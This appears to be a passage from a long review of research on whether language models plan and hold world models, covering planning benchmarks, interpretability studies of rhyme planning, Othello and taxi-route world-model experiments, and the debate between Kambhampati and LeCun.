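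Their paper is from 2026, but they tested Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model that is not a reasoning model. They limited its output to 2,048 tokens. They also told it to reason through the effects of each action but return only the final plan, so it could not write its reasoning down. The drop amounts to 11 fewer problems solved out of 40, and the 95% confidence intervals for the first and last scores (52.0% to 79.9% and 26.3% to 55.4%) overlap slightly. The study is good evidence that names affected this model, since every version of a problem has the same solutions. It provides little evidence about models with reasoning training.

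The 8-puzzle results are harder to dismiss because a stronger model failed most of the puzzles. In an 8-puzzle, eight numbered tiles slide around a 3 × 3 grid with one empty space, and the aim is to put them in order. No solvable starting position needs more than 31 moves. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave 50 of these puzzles to four models without tools. GPT-5 (Thinking) solved at most 30%, when the prompt demonstrated a simple search method. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle, and only when the prompt had no worked examples.

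Gemini's most common error was an illegal move, which suggests that it had lost track of the board. Schepanowski and Ling then gave the models up to three more attempts at each failed puzzle, starting from the last legal position, and told them what the error was and how long the shortest solution was. GPT-5's success rate rose to 68%. Some of the benefit came from the extra attempts alone, since Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 18% when the researchers repeated the request without feedback.

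In a final experiment, Schepanowski and Ling gave the models a list of legal moves and asked for one move at a time. No model solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5 returned to an earlier position in every puzzle, which ended the attempt. They conclude that the models plan poorly even when they don't have to work out which moves are legal.

The set-up gives another reason for the failure. Each request showed the model the current board, the legal moves and its previous move, but not the earlier positions or any plan it had made. A model that had worked out a complete 20-move solution could use only the first move and then had to start again. If it found a different route the next time, it might undo its own progress. A fairer test would have let the model keep its plan from one request to the next.

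*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler puzzle. A player stands at one end of a corridor, with a target at the other end and a single box in between. The player only has to walk straight ahead, pushing the box to the target. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B on corridors of up to 100 squares. All three became much less accurate when the solution needed more than about 25 moves.

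This task requires almost no planning, although the paper's summary calls the failure a limit on forward planning. Monti and colleagues themselves mainly blame counting. The model receives the corridor as a long row of identical characters and has to write exactly the right number of moves. A model with a 5% chance of losing count at each square would get 60% of 10-move corridors right but only 21% of 30-move corridors. Giving GPT-5-mini a classical planner improved its accuracy only modestly. The planner solved the problems it received, but GPT-5-mini often described a corridor of the wrong length, which supports the counting explanation.

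### Why the results disagree

The table sets the main conditions of the four studies side by side.

| Study | Model | Tools | Token limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrêa and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 65,536 for reasoning | 245 of 360 problems; 231 obfuscated |
| Debnath and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B | None | 2,048 | 27 of 40 problems; 16 with all names replaced |
| Schepanowski and Ling | GPT-5 (Thinking) | None | 64,000 | 15 of 50 puzzles at the first attempt |
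| Monti and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | None in the main test | 32,768 | Steep decline beyond about 25 moves |

None of these results involved tools, so tool use doesn't explain the disagreement. Most of the difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B comes from the models and how much they could reason. GPT-4.1, which like Qwen2.5-72B lacks reasoning training, failed every obfuscated problem that Corrêa and colleagues set.

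They don't explain GPT-5's trouble with the 8-puzzle. GPT-5 had a generous token limit, and it solved 57% of Corrêa and colleagues' problems under their original names. The kind of problem probably matters. The 8-puzzle has no method as simple as putting every block on the table, since moving one tile into place often pushes another out. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did poorly on full Sokoban puzzles, where a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. It solved 15 of 45, though the best classical planner solved only 22.

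How a problem is written also matters. A formal description names every object and location, whereas SokoBench makes the model count characters. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote valid plans of more than 200 actions from formal descriptions, so 25 moves can't be a general limit on how far ahead language models can plan. None of the three less favourable studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro or any newer model.

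The strongest models can therefore produce valid plans for large and unfamiliar problems, most reliably when a general recipe exists. They do this with long written reasoning, so their success is little evidence of whether a model looks ahead within a single step of its writing.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Implicit planning is planning that a model does in its internal activations without writing it down. Rhyming poetry is a convenient place to look for it, because the last word of one line determines the sound of a word that the model won't write until the end of the next.

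In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense. A model could write most of the line before choosing a rhyme, or it could choose "rabbit" first and write a line that leads to it.

The researchers broke the model's activations down into "features", patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. This changed the middle of the line as well as the rhyme, removing the comparison with "like".

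The researchers could also insert a word that didn't rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", the model would normally have written about a "peaceful night". When they switched on the feature for "green" at the line break, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Across 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

This is direct evidence that the model had chosen a word in advance and that the choice affected the words before it. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object that the evidence comes from a few persuasive examples in one model. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment because Claude's weights are not public. Three studies from 2026 looked for the same behaviour in models that anyone can download.

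### Telling a plan from a correlation

Researchers divide implicit planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model represents a goal word before it is time to write it. In backward planning, the model uses that representation to choose the words that lead up to the goal word.

Researchers often look for forward planning by training a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict a later word from the model's current activations. But a successful probe doesn't prove that the model plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, although the model needs no plan to continue the sequence. A probe can also find information that the model never uses.

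To conclude that a model plans, Hanna and Ameisen require evidence that its representation of a goal word causes it to write both that word and the words that lead up to it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would not be backward planning, because the model would have written "is" next whatever the capital was.

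In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than probes a word later. On ordinary text, by contrast, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did.

They then applied activation patching to check whether the models used this information. They ran a model on two versions of a first line, one ending in "fright" and the other in "fear". They copied the activations at one position from the "fear" version into the "fright" version and let the model write the second line. If those activations carry the rhyme the model will use, the line should now rhyme with "fear". The table shows how often this worked across five pairs of first lines.

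| Second lines that took the other rhyme (%) | Patched at the last word of line one | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. In the other models, the probes detected real information, but it had almost no effect on the rhyme. Patching in activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather hardly ever produced the other rhyme, so the effect didn't come from just disturbing the model.

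The high figures for the last word are weak evidence of planning. Changing the activations at "fright" to those for "fear" is much like changing the word in the prompt. A model with no plan would respond the same way if it attended to the first line when it needed a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 models do roughly this. Near the end of the second line, features that signal an approaching line ending make the model attend to the end of the first line and carry the rhyming sound forward.

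In Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, information about the rhyme moves to the line break about halfway through the network's layers. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, the individual units of its attention layers. They tested only five pairs of lines, but Maar and colleagues found the same thing with a different method. When they altered activations at the line break, the rhyme changed substantially only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B.

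### Whether the line leads up to the rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At the end of a couplet's first line, they strengthened the features for a new rhyming sound, a technique called steering. The 14-billion-parameter model then used the new rhyme in about 40% of its couplets, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. This is forward planning by their definition, but the studies disagree more about backward planning.

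Steering also changed the middle of the second line, and the researchers tested whether this change made the new rhyme more likely. They removed the last word from two versions of the line, one written with steering and one without, and had the steered model finish each. It produced the new rhyme about equally often from both, which suggests that the model had done little in the middle of the line to prepare for the rhyme.

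Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 models. They removed the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then asked each model to complete what was left. Nothing in the remaining text showed that it was part of a rhyme, but every model still produced a word with the original rhyming sound more often than chance.

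A line could lead to the right rhyme by accident, because a line about darkness might end in "night" whatever came before it. To allow for this, the researchers also steered the models towards a different rhyme while leaving the first line unchanged. Gemma-2-9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Without the first line and last word, the steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as the normal lines led to the old one.

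The two teams studied some of the same models, so the difference probably comes from their tests. Maar and colleagues removed every other clue to the rhyme, so even a slight hint in the remaining words could raise the score above chance. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on while the model finished the line, which already pushed it strongly towards the new rhyme, so a helpful line could add little. Their result shows that the preparation is weak compared with the steering, but doesn't show that it is absent.

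Both teams found signs that the preparation usually comes late in the line. In Gemma-2-9B, two attention heads carry most of the rhyme's influence, and they mainly affect words near the end of the line. In the largest Qwen3 model that Hanna and Ameisen examined, features for a particular word, such as "night", became active just before a phrase like "in the night" in a minority of couplets, so the model seems to plan the phrase but not the whole line. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the chosen word could change the structure of the whole line.

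### Looking a word or two ahead

The clearest evidence of backward planning in small models comes from the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before "accountant" but "a" before "bookkeeper", so it needs some information about the noun to choose the article correctly.

Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3-14B wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". In Qwen3-14B, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Removing such features made "an" less likely. Strengthening them made "an" much more likely in cases where a model had wrongly written "a". Both changes had little effect where "a" was correct, presumably because "a" is the more common article and needs no planning.

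The researchers also tested sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to work out that one dog remains before it can choose "is" over "are". Planning features had a similar effect there. Since "is 1" is not a stock phrase, this is evidence against the objection that the model simply retrieves "an accountant" as one unit.

Maar and colleagues tested how models choose between "a" and "an" by steering them at the question mark, before the answer began. Steering from a noun like "eye" towards one like "heart" shifted the article from "an" to "a" in all 23 models. They conclude that implicit planning is universal and begins at about 1 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen say it emerges with scale, because only their larger models reliably got the article right without steering. These findings are compatible, because a small model's link between the noun and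 the article may be too weak to overcome its preference for "a" unless steering strengthens the representation of the noun.

Training also affects planning, as model size does. In Maar and colleagues' tests, instruction-tuned models generally showed more planning than their base versions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing puts little pressure on a model to plan backwards, as Bachmann and Nagarajan argued with their path-star task, and that reinforcement learning might put more. Neither Hanna and Ameisen nor Maar and colleagues measured the effect of reinforcement learning separately.

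Longer-range planning may occur when a model explains an answer. Maar and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which a prompt biased a model towards a wrong answer and the model wrote a chain of thought justifying it. The model seems to have chosen the answer first and written the reasoning to fit, which would be implicit planning over whole paragraphs. However, those experiments changed the prompt rather than intervening on the model's activations, so they don't identify a representation of the answer that shaped the reasoning.

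## Whether language models represent the situations they describe

To compare possible actions, a planner needs a world model, meaning some way of predicting what each action would lead to. Researchers use the term loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lists uses ranging from video generators to learned simulators, and notes that some people see a world model in any rule for choosing actions. Much of the disagreement about whether language models have world models comes from confusing three versions of the same claim that differ in strength.

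Suppose a model reads a story in which a key is in a red box.

- The key's location is decodable if a probe can predict it from the model's activations.
- The model uses this representation if editing the activations to indicate a blue box changes the output as it should, so that a character who wants the key now opens the blue box.
- The representation is coherent if the model can also answer questions about departures from the usual course of events, such as where the key would be if someone had swapped the contents of the boxes.

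Counterfactual questions test only whether a representation is coherent. The rhyme probes showed that most models had a decodable representation they did not use. A model can also use a representation that is incoherent, because an ordinary story may never require more than the next likely step.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

The standard evidence that a model uses a representation comes from the board game Othello. Each move places a disc so that a line of the opponent's discs lies between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, each written as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, without the rules or any indication that there was a board.

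Othello-GPT's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because the rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

Working out the state of an Othello board from a list of moves takes some calculation, since a disc can change colour many times. A small neural network used as a probe predicted from Othello-GPT's activations whether a square was empty, black or white, with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on a network with random weights.

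The researchers then edited the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted each legal move the model missed and each illegal move it predicted as an error. The model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the edit had made no difference. On 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. No training game could have contained these positions, so Othello-GPT must have been predicting moves from its representation of the board.

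Li and colleagues found that linear probes, the simplest kind, did badly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that this was because the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate, while those for colour reached only 75%. Nanda and colleagues could then change the network's representation of a square by adding a vector to the activations at each layer, which worked as well as the earlier method.

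These edits resemble a counterfactual question, except that the researchers carry out what Pearl calls the intervention, and the model only has to predict the next move. If a user asked "What if this disc were white?", the model would have to make that change to its own representation and keep everything else the same.

Othello-GPT doesn't seem to rely only on its internal representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and more often towards the end. Most empty squares are legal moves by then, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. Editing the board representation still changed the model's moves late in the game, which suggests that the network combines several methods.

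In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They trained the models on Othello games and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. The result therefore doesn't depend on one small network, though it leaves open whether a language model forms anything similar when it reads ordinary prose.

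### Good directions until a detour

Legal moves alone are weak evidence that a model represents a board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that ignores the board and chooses columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full. Two positions can also allow the same next move but differ in what they allow much later, so a good test has to check longer sequences of moves.

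Vafa and colleagues propose two such measures. "Compression" tests whether a model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same situation. "Distinction" tests whether it correctly identifies how the allowed continuations differ when two histories lead to different situations.

They applied these measures to transformers trained on taxi trips in Manhattan. Each training example gave a start, a destination and the compass direction to take at every intersection. One model learned from the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, and another from random routes. On new trips, the shortest-route model found the shortest possible route 97% of the time, and a linear probe could decode its current intersection with 91% accuracy. It seemed to have learned the map by these two standards, which are the most often used, but it scored only 10% on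 compression and recovered only 20% of the continuations that should have distinguished one situation from another.

The researchers then forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's chosen direction with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table shows how often the model still produced a valid route.

| Valid routes (%), by chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
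|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on random routes | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

Based on the totals in the paper, the shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns. On a trip of that length, a 1% chance of a detour at each turn leads to at least one detour about 32% of the time. The fall from 99% to 69% therefore suggests that a single detour usually made the trip fail.

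The random-route model was larger and had far more training data, but this can't fully explain its success. A third model was just as large and learned from 1.7 billion tokens of slightly varied shortest routes. It completed only 4% of its trips when the chance of a detour was 10% and each detour took the direction the model had rated least likely. It probably helped the random-route model that its training routes included streets no sensible route would use.

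Even the random-route model didn't have a coherent map. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the streets from its directions, some had impossible orientations and others would have had to pass over other streets. When the researchers instead added random errors to correct directions at the same rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional errors don't explain the model's incoherent map.

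Yet this model handled nearly all detours while scoring only 50% on compression. One reason may be that the measure is strict. A pair of histories fails completely if the model gives some continuation a probability slightly above 1% after one and slightly below 1% after the other. A model can be inconsistent in this way and still give good directions.

Training data had the same effect in Othello. The Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on both measures and kept playing almost perfectly after forced moves, but a version trained on championship games failed as soon as moves were forced.

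Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on puzzles about where each of three people sits. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, GPT-4 treated them as equivalent only 21% of the time. The best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 110B, did so 53% of the time. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model.

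### Predicting orbits without the law of force

Planetary motion offers a clearer test because its underlying rule is simple. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and the sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Earlier in the 17th century, Johannes Kepler had predicted orbits accurately by treating them as ellipses, without a law of force. Newton's law also applied to problems that Kepler's ellipses couldn't address.

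In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then gave it a small number of true forces and trained it to predict the rest. A model that had been calculating orbits from forces should have done this easily, but the transformer predicted the forces poorly.

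A larger version of the test used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The program found a different formula for the model's predicted forces in each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. One formula made the force proportional to the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a mass. The same program recovered Newton's law every time when the predictions came from a simple method that had access to the true masses and positions.

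Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it applies a different law to each sample. But the search always returns some formula, so five strange formulas might only mean that the predictions followed no simple law.

They also ran a small experiment on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given a planet's position at 450 points in time and the true force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. The predictions were mostly poor, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. These models can surely state Newton's law when asked, so the experiment tested whether they would recognise where it applied.

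*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the orbit model's failure partly to how it received positions. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. The model had to learn from scratch that interval 3,500 lies next to interval 3,501, and it learned this only roughly. Without an accurate representation of distance, it could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

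Liu and colleagues trained transformers on plain numerical coordinates, adding noise to keep small errors from growing, and found that what the models represented depended on how many earlier positions they were given. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999). Models given more positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so better prediction led to Kepler's method rather than Newton's.

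Training on prediction can therefore produce an accurate representation of the forces, at least in a simplified simulation. But the evidence comes from probes, so it shows only that the force is decodable. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model based on forces would cope better with situations outside its training data, but they did not test this. A question such as "What if a passing star pulled on the planet?" would distinguish the two methods, because the planet would no longer follow the old ellipse.

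### What a patchwork of rules would predict

The main alternative to a coherent world model is a set of special-case rules, each reliable in situations like those it was learned from. A model trained on taxi routes might learn to turn left at a particular corner when heading for a particular neighbourhood, without learning where that corner is relative to the rest of the city.

Such a model should be almost perfect on ordinary cases and fail abruptly when an event creates a situation its rules don't cover. It should also treat the same situation differently depending on how it arose. More varied training should help it handle more cases but may not make its rules consistent. The taxi models showed all of these patterns.

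A patchwork can also leave out details that don't affect the next step. In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained Othello models to output the whole board. The models often got squares wrong, yet the incorrect board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one. In further tests, models tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. Training on the next move had apparently taught the models enough about the board to choose that move.

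Other results from the same study suggest that the models had learned more than that. The researchers took a transformer trained to predict Othello moves and trained it further to identify which colour had more discs. It was 95.6% accurate, compared with 75.4% for an identical network without the earlier training. Finding legal moves doesn't require counting discs, so some of what the model had learned about the board carried over to a new task. A single network can evidently contain both a partial representation of the situation and a collection of shortcuts.

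### Keeping track of a situation in text

Most of this evidence comes from small networks trained on one game or one kind of data. Large language models learn from text about many different situations. Researchers have mostly studied how these models keep track of a situation by asking them what a box contains after a series of changes.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that models reading about objects in boxes tend to work out a box's contents when a question asks about it, using the relevant earlier statements, rather than updating a full picture of the boxes as they read. For example, a model that has read that someone put an apple in box A and later moved it to box B might not combine these facts until a question mentions one of the boxes. Qwen3 models seem to do something similar with rhymes, looking back to the first line near the end of the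 second.

The paper suggests that pretraining does little to train a model to work out information that isn't relevant to its current prediction. A model that works out only what is relevant has no complete representation of the boxes for a probe to find, but it can still answer correctly. It might even handle a counterfactual premise well, since it could gather the premise along with the other statements. So the absence of a decodable representation is weak evidence that a model can't reason about a situation.

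*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters can track entities through natural stories, and that models can do this better than people. It notes that earlier studies used artificial tasks and lacked a human comparison. Tracking a story as it unfolds still doesn't test counterfactual reasoning, because a reader could do it perfectly and fail to work out how the story would have gone if one event had been different.

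### What a capable agent's choices must reveal

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) prove from what an agent can achieve that its choices must contain information about its environment. By "world model" they mean knowledge of how actions change the environment, whereas in the Othello research the term usually means a representation of the current board.

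The theorem makes these assumptions about the environment:

- It has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions, and the agent always sees the current state.
- The next state depends only on the current state and the action, with probabilities that never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.

The agent always picks the same action when given the same goal and history. Each goal is either a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The theorem assumes bounded regret, which means that for every such goal the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, or at least 90% of it if δ is 0.1.

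Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ whose error, for n greater than 1, satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The estimate has to be more accurate if the agent can achieve longer sequences of sub-goals or performs closer to perfectly. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51 and about 0.05 when n is 201.

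In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose a stiff door opens on 35% of pushes. The agent can press a left button and then try to have the door open at most k times in 20 pushes, or press a right button and then try to have it open more than k times. A perfect agent presses the button for the more likely result. The chance of at most 6 openings is 42% and the chance of at most 7 is 60%, so the agent switches from right to left when k goes from 6 to 7. An observer who sees the switch can infer that the door opens on roughly a third of pushes.

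The goals have to extend over several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next state without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. In a simulated environment with 20 states, they trained agents that failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The researchers could still recover the probabilities fairly accurately, and the average error shrank as the agents became able to achieve longer goals.

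*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't fully observe their environment. The extended version requires δ to be below 1/2, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two goals could do half as well as a perfect one, and its choices would reveal nothing.

The extended theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the hidden states, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. After a good first choice, it can move at random, because there is no time limit. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could achieve them perfectly without knowing the underlying environment. The extension therefore shows less than it seems to about systems that learn from limited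 observations.

Nobody has shown that a language model meets the conditions of either theorem. Good performance on one kind of goal doesn't satisfy them, so the shortest-route taxi model is not a counterexample. In the planning tests where language models do best, the prompt describes what every action does. An observer could recover those rules from the model's choices, but the rules might come from the prompt rather than from anything the model had learned about the world.

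Another objection, which Richens and colleagues acknowledge, is that the theorem proves that a policy contains information about the environment, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem without predicting anything. In the terms used for activations, the theorem shows that the environment is decodable from the agent's behaviour, but leaves open whether the agent uses a representation of it.

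Even an agent that used these probabilities might be unable to answer some counterfactual questions. The probabilities describe the results of actions, which belong to Pearl's level of intervention. A question about what would have happened in one particular case can also require abduction, as in Pearl's coin-guessing game.

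## Whether failure on counterfactuals shows that models cannot plan

A planner has to work out what each possible action would lead to. If language models are bad at working out what would happen, perhaps they can't plan. In steps, the argument is:

1. Planning means comparing the results of actions not yet taken.
2. Comparing such results is counterfactual reasoning.
3. Language models fail at counterfactual reasoning.
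4. Therefore language models do not plan. When they produce a good plan, they are recalling one.

### Kambhampati and LeCun

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, defends a version of the conclusion that language models cannot plan. He argues that they do "approximate retrieval", rebuilding plausible text word by word from what they absorbed in training. His main evidence is that GPT-4's planning scores fell sharply when his group obfuscated the problems. He adds that training a model on solved planning problems might improve its guesses, but would only turn planning into a memory task.

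Kambhampati's group partly revised this view when reasoning models appeared. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) said that OpenAI seemed to have trained o1 to be an "approximate reasoner", unlike earlier models. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) called reasoning models a "clear step up" on simple planning problems, but described their training as "compiling reasoning into retrieval". An automatic check picks out the model's successful attempts, and the model learns to produce more like them. The paper left open whether such models have moved beyond retrieval. Kambhampati discusses the same question in a podcast episode, *Reasoning Models and Planning*.

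Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and founded AMI Labs, which develops world models, starts from the premise that planning requires foresight. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said in April that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions. He said an agent with a world model could predict those outcomes and use the predictions to plan. In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he says language models are "never going to get there" on planning and everyday common sense.

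LeCun's claims in Seoul in October 2026 were narrower. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports him as saying that language models do not reliably predict the consequences of actions, which allows that they sometimes do. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he also said current AI replays accumulated human knowledge except in mathematics and software development. He made this exception because mathematics and code involve predictable sequences and most of the real world doesn't, according to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (IT之家, 2026).

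Neither man relies on tests like the Paris question in these texts. Those tests bear on planning only if imagining the result of an action is counterfactual reasoning, and some researchers use "counterfactual" that way. In *SIMMER*, a benchmark of cooking plans, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tell models to imagine what each action would do before choosing it, and call this "counterfactual foresight".

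### Good plans without comparison

Planning plausibly involves comparing the results of possible actions, but people often act well without doing so. A commuter who catches the same train every morning may have last compared the routes years ago. A language model could also produce a good plan from habit, without comparing alternatives, so a good plan doesn't prove that the model planned.

This supports the sceptics up to a point. Kambhampati compares the problem to the job-interview question about why manhole covers are round. That question may have tested reasoning when it was first asked, but now it mostly tests whether the candidate has studied interview questions.

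A planner can also work out a method from the rules it has been given and then follow it, which falls between comparing possible futures and recalling a finished plan. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have done this when researchers rewrote Blocksworld as an abstract graph. However, Bohnet and colleagues can't explain how the model finds the right blocks in a shuffled description without reading through the whole list each time.

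Kambhampati uses a stricter standard and counts a shortcut as reasoning only if the reasoner can establish from first principles that it works. Few people could do that for the way they plan a journey or a meal, so models that fail to plan in this sense may still do as much as people usually do.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) makes an argument that doesn't depend on test scores. It points out that a language model spends the same time on every token, however hard the problem, and concludes that the model can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. This is a good argument about a single token, but it is weaker for a model that writes thousands of tokens before answering, because that model can write more when the problem is harder.

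Kambhampati and colleagues reply that older models also varied the length of their answers, and that the written steps may not be what produces the answer. They examined models trained to imitate the written-out searches of a planning program. A significant fraction of the searches they wrote were invalid under that program's rules, though the models sometimes still reached the right answer. So a long chain of thought doesn't prove that a model compared the options it wrote about.

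### Future actions need not contradict anything

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that comparing future actions is counterfactual reasoning. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to restart a server. It hasn't decided yet, so it can consider "If I restart it, users will lose their connection for a minute" without overriding any stored fact.

When an agent plans, it predicts the effects of its possible actions, which Pearl calls interventions. A counterfactual question such as "Would the server have crashed if I hadn't restarted it?" is harder because the agent also has to infer what was wrong with the server, a step called abduction. Strong reasoning models were nearly perfect on the programs in *Executable Counterfactuals* when they only had to predict the effect of an intervention, but lost accuracy when they first had to infer a hidden number. A model can therefore fail at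 abduction and still be good at predicting the effects of interventions. Planning problems in Blocksworld require no abduction, since the prompt describes every block and every action.

Some plans do require inferring a hidden fact, though. Suppose a customer who paid the caterer $353.88 for six trays is ordering eleven for next month. The customer doesn't know the service fee and has to infer it from the old bill, exactly as in the counterfactual version. A mechanic choosing a repair has a similar problem, because the best repair depends on a fault she can't see. Learning from a failed plan can also require a true counterfactual, such as whether it would have worked with two steps in the opposite order.

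Weak abduction should therefore make models worse at planning when something important is hidden, which is a much narrower limitation than being unable to plan.

### Competence and performance

The evidence that language models fail at counterfactual reasoning is also mixed. By early 2025, reasoning models had lost most of their belief bias on syllogisms. GPT-5 did little better than chance on causal questions, but the intended answers were debatable. Other tests, such as WhatIfBench, lack matched factual questions, so they cannot show whether a model's errors are specific to counterfactuals.

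Even a clear failure may not show that a model lacks an ability. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker says, including slips and unfinished sentences. The distinction applies to other skills too. Most people who know how to multiply would still get the wrong answer if they had to multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads.

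People also make mistakes under unfamiliar rules at things they know how to do. A French driver in Britain knows that traffic keeps to the left but may still turn into the wrong lane. She can still drive, and a model that makes mistakes in base 9 may likewise be able to add. GPT-4 did far better at base 9 sums when the prompt included solved examples, so its score without them understated what it could do with help.

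People don't share all of the models' failures on counterfactuals. When Lewis and Mitchell altered the alphabet in letter-string problems, people did about equally well with every version, but the models did worse with the altered ones.

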